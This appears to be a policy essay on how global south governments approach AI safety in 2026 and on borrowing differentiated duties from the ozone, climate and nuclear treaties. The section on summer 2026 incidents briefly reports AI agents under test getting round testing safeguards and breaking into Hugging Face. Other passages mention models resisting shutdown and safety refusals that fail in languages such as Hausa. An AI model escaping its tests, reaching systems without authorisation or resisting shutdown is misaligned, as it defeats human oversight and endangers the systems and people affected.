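Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that existing divides would widen if a few actors set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, and that a safety agenda could become a way of shutting countries out of the technology (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He wanted open UN forums with universal participation to deal with these questions.

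Dar also said that humans must limit the speed and nature of AI systems' future capabilities, a stronger demand than any in the Call for Control. Much of his concern was military. He warned of miscalculation and of commanders having too little time to decide, and Pakistan and a neighbouring rival both have nuclear weapons. In November, Pakistan's envoy returned to the Council to ask for guardrails against an AI arms race and for human control over nuclear decisions, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Pakistan is not neutral between the great powers on AI governance. Dar praised the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative that Pakistan joined as a founding member.

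Barbados also supports international rules, but Prime Minister Mia Mottley told the Assembly that a technology affecting every state "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said that national laws alone could not regulate AI, and that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on rules designed elsewhere.

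### Putting development first

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own AI models and decide how to use them. He also warned that misuse was worsening bias and eroding mutual respect (IANS, *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*, 2026), and said that a technology that had promised hope was now a source of anxiety (IANS, *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN*, 2026). But while other leaders asked for oversight of frontier models, he asked for greater inclusion of the global south (Outlook India, *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*, 2026).

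Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, said he did not want today's digital divide to become tomorrow's AI divide. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said much the same about an "intelligence divide". Her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Malaysia's foreign minister said the global south could not become a destination for data centres, with their demands on water, energy and land, while others made the decisions and took most of the gains.

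These governments said much less than Pakistan about what should happen at the frontier of AI development. A limit on the largest training runs would not obviously conflict with anything Rahman or Suminwa asked for. Their support would probably depend on whether the limit came with the technology and training they want.

### Rejecting a risk-first approach

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN General Assembly on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hand and save a life in a surgeon's (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). He attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between nations. The knife comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, because a knife cannot act on its own.

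Nigeria's record is more cautious than that line suggests. The government signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its national AI strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risk. In the same address, Shettima reaffirmed Nigeria's commitment to the Paris Agreement and asked for climate finance, so his government accepts duties to address a global danger when they come with funding and leave room for development. The head of Nigeria's IT agency used milder language that week and asked for a more inclusive approach, according to Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026).

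President Javier Milei of Argentina objected on principle, arguing that government control over AI innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised tax incentives, limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, and no pre-emptive regulation. These promises could affect risk directly if a developer facing strict rules elsewhere moved to Argentina, whereas Shettima's remark does not change what a company may do in Nigeria.

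### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

The British government invited 27 other states and the European Union to Bletchley Park in November 2023. All of them signed a declaration that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Eleven of the states, not counting China, belong to the Group of 77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China also signed, so a developing country could sign without offending either.

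Most developing countries were not invited to the Bletchley summit, and their priorities were clearer at the UN. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors and no vote. The resolution dealt with access, training and the gap between countries. Three months earlier, the Assembly had adopted an American-sponsored resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, also without a vote, so governments did not have to choose between capacity and safety.

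By February 2026 the summit series that began at Bletchley had reached New Delhi, its first host city in the global south, and its name had changed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Impact Summit". The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, reports that 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration by March. Security and trust is one of the declaration's seven themes, which also include economic growth, science and access to AI resources. Companies also made two voluntary commitments at the summit, neither about dangerous capabilities. They would study how people use AI in practice and test models in more languages and settings.

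The governments that signed in New Delhi were still interested in risk. Days before the summit, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the members of a scientific panel on AI, whose job includes assessing risks. According to allAfrica, Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries that took part in July's Global Dialogue had never before joined any discussion on AI.

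Of the eleven Group of 77 states that signed at Bletchley, only Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the first signatories of the Call for Control. The others may not have changed their minds. The new text contained more specific requests, and signing it meant taking a public position in the same week that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Norway and Finland also left the call open for further signatures. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

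The Bridgetown summit followed three days later. The organisers expected about 150 participants, some of them online, and planned no negotiated text. They excluded military uses of AI, which had been central to Pakistan's concerns, and devoted one of the roundtables to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. At the summit, Guterres proposed a common framework for managing AI risk. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the summit's outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the global south's AI capacity. Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

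At Bletchley, safety had mainly meant understanding and testing the most capable models. At Bridgetown, it also meant giving poorer countries the means to test those models themselves and to cope when something goes wrong. This wider meaning makes it easier for a government that puts development first to support a safety summit, but its support is harder to interpret because it may care only about the investment.

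### How much the incidents of summer 2026 explain

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts open-weight models and data for much of the AI industry. On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", a warning that Aguirre connects to the intrusion. Two days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the Security Council with Altman and Amodei.

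The incidents clearly influenced the Call for Control, which said that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Diplomats who had known loss of control mainly as a forecast now had a small, real example of it. The incidents probably also help explain why the Security Council wanted to hear from company executives.

The incidents explain much less about how the governments divided. APP's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025) reports that Pakistan's defence minister warned the Council in September 2025 that AI must not become a "technological monopoly". The worry about exclusion is therefore older than the incidents. India had organised its February summit around access and development, and Jaishankar gave much the same message in September. Nigeria accepted language about catastrophe in 2023 but spoke of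 paranoia after the incidents, the opposite of what one would expect if the incidents had determined its position. Of the seven launch signatories mentioned above from the Group of 77 and its neighbours, four had signed at Bletchley. The incidents could have persuaded the other three (Bahrain, Kazakhstan and South Africa) to sign, but Britain had not invited them in 2023, so nobody knows whether they would have signed then.

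Counts of speeches do not settle the question either. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI in 2026, compared with five four years earlier. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017. The totals differ because one official counted delegations and the other counted leaders, and perhaps because they used different criteria. Both baselines predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the increases span years of growing public interest as well as one summer of incidents. A count of leaders who mentioned AI would also include Milei, who spoke against regulating it.

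### What African governments write about risk

Ministers write their UN speeches for a foreign audience and keep them short. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers a wider set of documents. It examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten African states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries (twelve, according to the introduction) and the African Union. Iluobe and Selvan judged the collection too small and varied to sort by topic with software, so they read each document in full and graded it by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. They also graded the strategies on how detailed their institutional plans were.

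All fourteen strategies got a "high" grade for emphasis on development. The grades for safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety in the strategy | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | 5 | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | 1 | South Africa |
| Low | 6 | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

A government can get a high grade without worrying about catastrophe, because the safety column covers ethics, regulation and risk of every kind. Most of what Iluobe and Selvan found under it concerns disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs, which they call "proximate" risks. In both sets of documents, governments said little about what Iluobe and Selvan call "structural" risks, meaning concentration of power, weakened democratic oversight and advanced systems whose goals conflict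 with human welfare.

Based on speeches and statements, Iluobe and Selvan put Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda in a group that talks mainly about growth. Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda combine ambition for growth with some discussion of risk. Kenya, South Africa, Morocco and the African Union put more weight on regulation and responsible use. Consistent with this grouping, Kenya and South Africa were later the only two African states among the first signatories of the Call for Control. Ethiopia's Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said that his country's slumber worries him more than AI, but the country's strategy covers safety far more than its leaders' speeches do.

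The grades are judgements, and Iluobe and Selvan do not report checking whether a second reader would give the same ones. They included only speeches mainly about AI and left out some material because of language. They also note that most African states have no AI strategy, so their sample covers the continent's most engaged governments. If those governments say little about catastrophe, the rest probably say even less. But public documents are a poor guide to what officials privately worry about. A ministry may leave loss of control out of its strategy because it sees nothing it could do about it.

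### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Warnings of catastrophe arouse suspicion partly because they compete for the limited time of ministers, officials and journalists with the damage AI is already doing in the countries concerned. Iluobe and Selvan mention doctored audio and automated accounts that inflamed ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election, and an attempt to use AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. If a summit spends its two days on systems that do not yet exist, officials may never address these problems. The companies warning of catastrophe may also benefit, because they appear responsible while nobody asks them to pay for harm their products are already causing. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as priorities.

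Their own findings weaken part of the argument that concern about catastrophe distracts governments from present harms. African governments rarely mention catastrophe, so it can hardly be why they neglect those harms. Enthusiasm for development is a much likelier cause. The strategies with low grades for safety contain little about either future systems or present harms such as election fraud. The distraction argument is more convincing for international meetings, where a few rich governments have often set the agenda and a small delegation cannot attend every session.

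Some work addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks. The UN's scientific panel finds that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa, the failure affects Hausa speakers now and gives criminals anywhere a way round the safeguard. A national team that responds to cyberattacks can deal with ordinary fraud as well as an AI agent that has escaped human control. But the overlap is only partial. Testing whether an unreleased model in California would resist shutdown does not help a Kenyan who has lost a job to a chatbot, and a government that sends its only AI specialist to negotiate about such tests has none left to advise the labour ministry.

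### Whether safety rules would freeze the present hierarchy

Dar's worry about gatekeeping has precedents. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India has always refused to join because it considers the treaty discriminatory, and Pakistan has stayed out too. In AI, the American directive of June 2026 shut out foreign nationals whatever their purpose. A licensing rule could also exclude newcomers without naming any country, because a fixed approval cost that Google can afford may be too high for an Indian start-up.

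A limit on frontier development mainly restrains the companies at the frontier. Suppose, as an invented example, that the leaders improve by ten points a year on an ability index, and that a follower 20 points behind improves by eight. After one year the gap is 22 points. If the leaders agree to improve by only five, the gap shrinks to 17. If the same agreement also cuts off the follower's supply of chips, so that it improves by only two, the gap grows to 23. Whether slowing the leaders narrows the gap therefore depends on what happens to the follower. The example is slightly too favourable to slowing the leaders, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would probably slow down too. If both improved by five points, the gap would stay at 20.

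For now, a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not affect India's Sarvam, so it would not conflict with the right to national models that Jaishankar asserts. That would change if the threshold fell or an Indian company reached it. Open-weight models are a harder case. Governments that cannot pay for American services rely on them, and a ban on releasing dangerous ones would take away their cheapest route to advanced AI. But such a ban might also be among the most useful safety rules, because a release cannot be undone.

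The Call for Control anticipates some of this. It says that governments must address the risks without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and that countries in all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Such access would help Pakistan judge whether a safety claim is honest. But the Call doesn't promise access to models or chips, so Dar could reasonably say that his condition remains unmet.

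### Whether poor countries have more urgent needs

The Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa should not be discussing AI while its people lack electricity. A more careful version of the argument treats AI safety as a luxury good, which a country pays for once it has met its basic needs. Hiring nurses will certainly save lives, while hiring experts on loss of control will barely change the chance of catastrophe, because the government has so little influence over AI developers. If AI can relieve poverty, delaying it also does harm. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century's worth of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa is far lower, at about 4% more output over ten years under the right conditions, so it is also uncertain how much countries would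 lose by being cautious.

Iluobe and Selvan reply that the most important risks for African countries are already present or building up now, so addressing them is not a luxury that governments can postpone. They also argue that the trade-off between safety and development is partly a product of politics, including the influence of technology companies. Both replies are persuasive about surveillance or election fraud, which a government can partly control at home. They give a poor country less reason to spend money on preventing a loss of control over AI in California.

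Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, answer more directly. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that match or exceed humans at economically valuable work, which they expected within five to ten years. They argue that such systems would do particular damage in the global south, in six ways:

- **Income.** Many of these countries compete through cheap labour. If AI can do call-centre and IT work, companies in rich countries may stop paying for it abroad, and better robots could later do the same to factory jobs.
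- **War.** Africa, Asia and the Middle East have the most armed conflicts, and AI could make them larger, more frequent and more severe.
- **Repression.** Governments in Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to watch critics, and weak or corrupt courts offer little protection.
- **Manipulation.** Surveys find more trust in AI in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer ones, so people may be easier to deceive.
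- **Culture.** Developers train models largely on Western text, and the people or principles that correct the models' answers add further Western assumptions.
- **Mass death.** A system pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare could resist correction, acquire resources and power, and kill very large numbers of people.

The first five are good reasons to think these countries are unusually exposed, although much of the evidence on jobs and war consists of forecasts. The sixth is not, because a system that killed everyone would leave Nigeria no worse off than Norway. Abungu and colleagues argue that a smaller disaster would be worse for the global south because it would be especially unjust for people to die from a technology that others built and mainly profited from. That injustice affects what the victims are owed, but it doesn't make the disaster more likely to happen there.

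Abungu and colleagues also argue that a poor country cannot wait and protect itself later, because users can get round a national block with a virtual private network and the data centres running a model may be in another country. At the end of 2024, they knew of no regulator in the global south that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They therefore want governments to act while developers are still building the systems, by appointing expert groups on highly capable AI, covering it in national policy and forming coalitions to press companies and Western governments.

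Voting for a testing requirement, signing an appeal or sharing a few specialists with neighbouring countries costs little, so having more urgent needs is a poor reason to refuse. It is a good reason for Malawi not to build a large testing institute of its own. A small expert group would also help a ministry decide which AI products to buy for its hospitals.

### What governments sign and what they fund

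Neither the Call for Control nor the New Delhi Declaration commits a signatory to spend a particular sum on safety, and governments sign such statements for several purposes. The United Arab Emirates signed the Call and also earns money from the data centres that frontier developers need. In his paragraphs on AI, Shettima listed Nigerian investment in broadband, research institutions and entrepreneurship, but did not mention testing. Iluobe and Selvan warn that the strategies they read may set ambitions beyond what the governments can carry out, particularly on safety, where the governments probably do not yet have all the institutions needed to apply what they wrote.

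Joining a working institution is a somewhat better sign of commitment than signing a declaration, because it also takes staff. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, through which governments compare methods of testing models. It also signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Call, and few other governments in the global south have a record this consistent.

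The shortage is worse in the services a country would need during an incident. Gill, quoting the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A finance minister in a low-income country could believe the warnings about AI and still have nobody to call if an AI agent got into the treasury's computers.

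## How the ozone and climate treaties gave states different obligations

If a treaty obliged every country to keep a team on call for AI incidents, Norway could comply within weeks, while most low-income countries could not comply at all. Governments met the same difficulty when they negotiated over the ozone layer and the climate, and they responded by giving states different duties. Lawyers call this differentiation. It has three forms, and a single treaty can use them all:

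- The duties themselves can differ. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries had to limit their greenhouse gas emissions and developing countries did not.
- The deadlines can differ. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developing countries had to give up the same ozone-destroying chemicals as rich countries, but later.
- A duty can depend on help. A developing country can report that it is unable to meet its Montreal duties because the promised money and technology did not arrive.

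Climate lawyers call the underlying principle "common but differentiated responsibilities". All states must act, but in proportion to their responsibility for the problem and their capability to deal with it.

### The ozone treaty

In the 1980s most refrigerators and air conditioners used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Rich countries used most of the world's CFCs. People in China and India were only beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers, and their governments did not want to pay for damage that other countries had mostly caused.

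The compromise was Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol. The current wording, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 5*, covers any developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-destroying chemicals per person per year either when it joined or at some point before 1999. These Article 5 countries could delay compliance by ten years to meet their "basic domestic needs". Their use had to stay below 0.3 kilograms per person throughout the delay, so they could not catch up with the United States, where people used more than a kilogram each.

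In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, with Article 5 countries given until 2010. In 1992 the rich countries moved their own deadline from 2000 to 1996, which widened the gap to fourteen years. But the final limit was zero for everyone, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Governments repeated the pattern for HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced CFCs. Article 5 countries had to freeze their use in 2013, cut it by 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025, and must reach zero in 2030, with a small allowance until 2040 for servicing old equipment and a few special uses.

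Article 5 also states that developing countries' ability to comply depends on finance and technology from richer ones. If a country has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties discuss the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can open non-compliance proceedings against that country.

The next replacements, HFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to reduce them too, and this time they divided the rich countries into two groups and the developing countries into another two. UNEP OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* sets out the timetable.

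| Group | First limit | Next cut | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most richer countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most Article 5 countries (Group 1) | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029 | 80% in 2045 |
| Ten hot Article 5 countries (Group 2) | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032 | 85% in 2047 |

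Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman). Their incomes vary widely, from Pakistan, which is poor, to the Emirates, which is about as rich per person as France, but they all have hot climates. Some substitutes for HFCs work less well in hot places, according to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Under a decision that UNEP publishes alongside the amendment, a technology review before 2028 could lead to a further two-year delay for Group 2 if demand grows fast enough.

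World use of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to almost nothing by 2010. UNEP reports that 173 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs by July 2026. Without the amendment, scientists expected HFC emissions to grow from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The agreed cuts should prevent more than 80 billion tonnes by 2050.

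The delays also had drawbacks. CFC use in developing countries kept rising in the early 1990s, and smugglers brought thousands of tonnes a year into the United States, some of it from countries that could still make CFCs legally. In 2018, eight years after the final deadline, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted, but air sampling could not detect a banned AI model.

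Delayed limits can also reward countries for using more in the meantime. Most Article 5 countries' HFC limits depend partly on how much they used from 2020 to 2022, so each extra tonne in those years raised their later allowance. HFC use in Article 5 countries peaked in 2022 and then fell before any limit applied, which UNEP calls a significant achievement. The timing is also consistent with countries increasing their use while it counted towards their allowance and then cutting back. The totals alone are not enough to tell whether this happened.

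The classification also became outdated. South Korea and Singapore are now among the richest countries in Asia, but both are still Article 5 countries. This did limited damage because the schedules converge, so a country in the wrong group gets some extra years but must still meet the same obligations.

### The climate treaties

The 1992 UN climate convention also asked developed countries to take the lead. Under Article 3, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, all parties should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". But the convention sorted countries with a list, whereas the ozone treaty used a threshold of 0.3 kilograms. Annex I named the members of the OECD, a group of rich market economies, together with Russia and other former communist states in Europe. Every other country counted as developing,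 whether it was as poor as Chad or as rich as Singapore.

The legal scholar Rajamani (2026) points out in *Untangling the Gordian knot* that the annexes followed no fixed criteria and that governments in effect classified themselves. A country could move onto the Annex I list only with its consent. Mexico stayed off the list after joining the OECD in 1994, as did South Korea after joining in 1996.

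In 1995 governments agreed that the next climate treaty would contain no new commitments for developing countries. In July 1997, while the treaty was still being negotiated, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed any treaty that set new limits for rich countries unless developing countries accepted limits for the same period, and any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. It was not binding, but the United States cannot ratify a treaty of this kind without the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

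Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December. It set emissions targets only for the listed countries, which the Senate had opposed. Those countries had to bring their combined emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, and the American target was 7% below. President Clinton's government signed the treaty but never asked the Senate to approve it, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, partly because it exempted China and India.

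Exempting China was easy to defend in 1997, when the average person there caused about a seventh of the emissions of the average American. It became much harder as China grew while staying in the same treaty class as Chad. China's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 2.5 billion tonnes in 1990, roughly a ninth of the world total, to about 12 billion in 2024, nearly a third. They passed American emissions around 2006.

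The countries that remained bound by Kyoto targets met them collectively, partly because heavy industry in the former communist states had collapsed before the treaty existed. World emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Kyoto had binding limits and the participation of developing countries, but it lacked the United States and did not restrain emissions where they were growing fastest.

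Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, and there are no lists of developed and developing countries. Rajamani describes this as a deliberate ambiguity, because countries can decide for themselves which they are. Negotiators also added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to the old principle, after the United States and China issued a joint statement in 2014. The United States could read the new words to mean that a country's duties grow as it gets richer, while China and India could maintain that nothing important had changed.

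The Paris Agreement brought the large developing countries into the same system of targets as everyone else. In 2025 China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, to 7 to 10% below their peak by 2035. Growth in fossil carbon dioxide emissions slowed from about 2% a year in the decade before Paris to less than 1% a year in the decade after, though partly because of cheap solar power. But a country that misses its target faces no penalty, and by 2024 world emissions were nearly 75% above their 1990 level. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026, even though Paris had removed the lists that separated developed from developing countries.

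Neither Kyoto nor Paris settled why states should have different duties. Many developing countries point to past emissions. Developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and industry released between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4%. Richer countries prefer to cite present capability, which does not imply blame. The International Court of Justice accepted both grounds in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Rajamani considers this significant because governments had refused to write historical responsibility into the treaties' main provisions.

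The judges also held that a state's status as developed or developing is "not static", and placed states on a spectrum from developed to least developed. Judge Xue Hanqin counted 40 developed states, 44 least developed states and 110 in between, and objected that the treaties contain no criteria for the middle group. The court did not decide whether being especially vulnerable should by itself change a state's duties. That question matters to Barbados, which could suffer badly from both climate change and AI while contributing almost nothing to either.

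### The nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two permanent classes. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons, while all other members must do without them and accept inspections. In return, those members get help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty probably helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do now. World stockpiles have also fallen, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But none of the five has disarmed, and in 2017, 122 governments voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

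The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off is fixed, so India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell it civilian fuel and technology anyway, so it got much of the benefit of membership without disarming. Some AI proposals have nevertheless used the treaty as a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, borrows some of its principles for a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. A limit on compute could avoid creating permanent classes of states if it applied equally everywhere, but not if states that had already passed the limit could keep what they had.

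### Proposals to apply the climate principle to AI

Published proposals to give states different duties on AI still contain little detail. An early one, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised in 2021, would revive the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities for AI and climate together. It arose from concern about AI's environmental impact, such as its carbon footprint, and did not address catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

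Two networks of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made a broader demand in July 2026, just before the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that they want the principle to govern AI cooperation between developed and developing countries, with global commitments to support locally led AI infrastructure and models in the global south. They also want a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including spyware and autonomous weapons. The forum has 45 member organisations and the alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

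The networks are mainly concerned with development and justice, and they do not say which state should test or stop a dangerous frontier model. Their division between developed and developing states would also make this hard to decide. They complain that a few American and Chinese corporations control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, but China's government calls China a developing country, which would place China among the states that receive help.

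Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh address catastrophic risk more directly. They propose that a country's duties depend on its level of development, its technological capacity and how strong its existing governance is. The leading developers would have to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the people those models affect would have a right to supervise. They argue that developing countries now carry heavy compliance burdens and have hardly any influence over decisions. But they set no thresholds for their criteria, and a state can rank high on one and low on another.

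### Sorting six states

An AI treaty could plausibly sort states by at least four criteria: whether their companies build the most dangerous systems (responsibility), whether their people can build, adapt or test advanced models (capability), how much compute they host, and whether they can afford to pay. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the last column gives approximate annual income per person.

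| State | Responsibility for the risk | Capability | Compute hosted | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | High | High | High ($85,000) |
| China | High | High | Medium to high | Medium ($13,000) |
| United Arab Emirates | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high | High ($50,000) |
| India | Low | Medium to high | Medium, with very large sites planned | Low ($2,700) |
| Kenya | Low | Low to medium | Low | Low ($2,200) |
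| Barbados | Low | Low | Low | High ($25,000) |

The United States ranks first or ties for first on every criterion, and Kenya ranks near the bottom on all of them. The other four states' ranks vary by criterion. Sorting by income per person would give Barbados heavier obligations than China, which makes little sense for a treaty about frontier AI. Income per person doesn't account for the size of an economy, and China's is more than two thousand times larger than that of Barbados. The UN considers both income per person and economic size when it sets its members' dues, and for 2025 to 2027 it charges the United States 22% of its regular budget and China 20%.

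The Emirates would have little responsibility for a model that an American company trained in Abu Dhabi if responsibility depends on the developer's nationality, but a good deal if it depends on where the model was trained. India has many skilled engineers but low incomes, so it could reasonably accept duties that need expertise and still ask others to pay for them.

Past responsibility also matters less for AI than for the climate. Much of the carbon dioxide that Britain released in 1900 is still warming the planet, whereas a language model from 2020 poses almost no danger today. States that profited from earlier AI development might owe money to others, but preventing a catastrophe depends on whoever controls the systems being built now.

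States also differ in their ability to govern AI, which is separate from their ability to build it. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) gives countries in the global north an average score of 55 and those in the global south 27. It found evidence that governments were implementing existing frameworks in 66% of cases in the north and 45% in the south. The index covers responsible AI in general, so it is only a loose guide to who could inspect a frontier laboratory, but it suggests that a single deadline for new regulators everywhere would be unrealistic.

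None of the four criteria works for every duty, so it makes more sense to choose a criterion for each duty. The Kigali negotiators did something similar when they gave the United Arab Emirates, a rich country, extra time because of its hot climate, which affects how easily a country can change coolants. The same approach to AI might produce duties like these.

| What triggers the duty | Illustrative duty | When it starts | Which of the six |
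|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over a frontier developer | Require tests before release, admit outside inspectors, be ready to halt a training run | Immediately | United States, China |
| A data centre big enough for frontier training | Register the largest runs, check who rents the chips, admit inspectors | Before the site opens | United States, China, UAE, and India once it has such a site |
| A national developer approaching the frontier | Report planned large runs, and take on the full frontier duties on arrival | When its models pass an agreed test | Possibly India or the UAE later |
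| Joining the treaty | Ban work that the treaty forbids, name an emergency contact | Within a year | All six |
| Joining the treaty | Run a trained incident team | Within a year for states that can, within five for others if help arrives | All six, with Kenya and perhaps Barbados in the later group |
| A large economy or high income | Share the costs in proportion to means | Every year | Mainly the United States, China and the UAE |

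A state can have several of these duties at once, and a new data centre or developer would change which ones it has. Barbados would pay a small amount, ban forbidden work and name an emergency contact. Kenya would also ban that work and name a contact within a year, but would get more time and help to build its incident team.

This arrangement would also avoid much of the trouble Kyoto had in the US Senate. The United States and China would have the same frontier duties from the same day, so a senator could not complain that the treaty restrained American companies but not their main rival. A treaty that set duties by whether states call themselves developing would invite that complaint. China said in 2025 that it would no longer seek new special treatment as a developing country at the World Trade Organization, which suggests it might accept equal duties in a field it helps to lead.

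### Why a grace period could be dangerous

Delaying Article 5 countries' duties was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly and small users cause little of it. Suppose, for illustration, that rich countries use 85 units of CFCs a year and developing countries use 15. If the rich countries stop at once and the others continue for ten years, the world uses 150 units over the decade instead of 1,000. Even with the delay, the treaty prevents 85% of the damage, and the ozone layer can recover later.

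A single AI system could cause a catastrophe, even in a country with very few of them. Suppose twenty states get a grace period, and each has a 0.1% chance per year that someone there causes a global catastrophe with AI. If these chances are independent, the total risk is about 2% over one year and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, over ten. A catastrophe would be just as large if it came from a state with a small share of the world's AI, and nobody could make up for it afterwards.

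The exemption could also increase the risk it allows, because a developer facing strict rules in California would have a reason to move to a country where the rules start ten years later. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for involving more countries may be that an AI regime has to be global to work, partly because bad actors can move or hide their location. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call this weakest-link problem a "barrel effect". Their warning is hard to reconcile with their support for differentiated duties, unless every state has to ban the most dangerous work and only the duties to test, build and pay differ.

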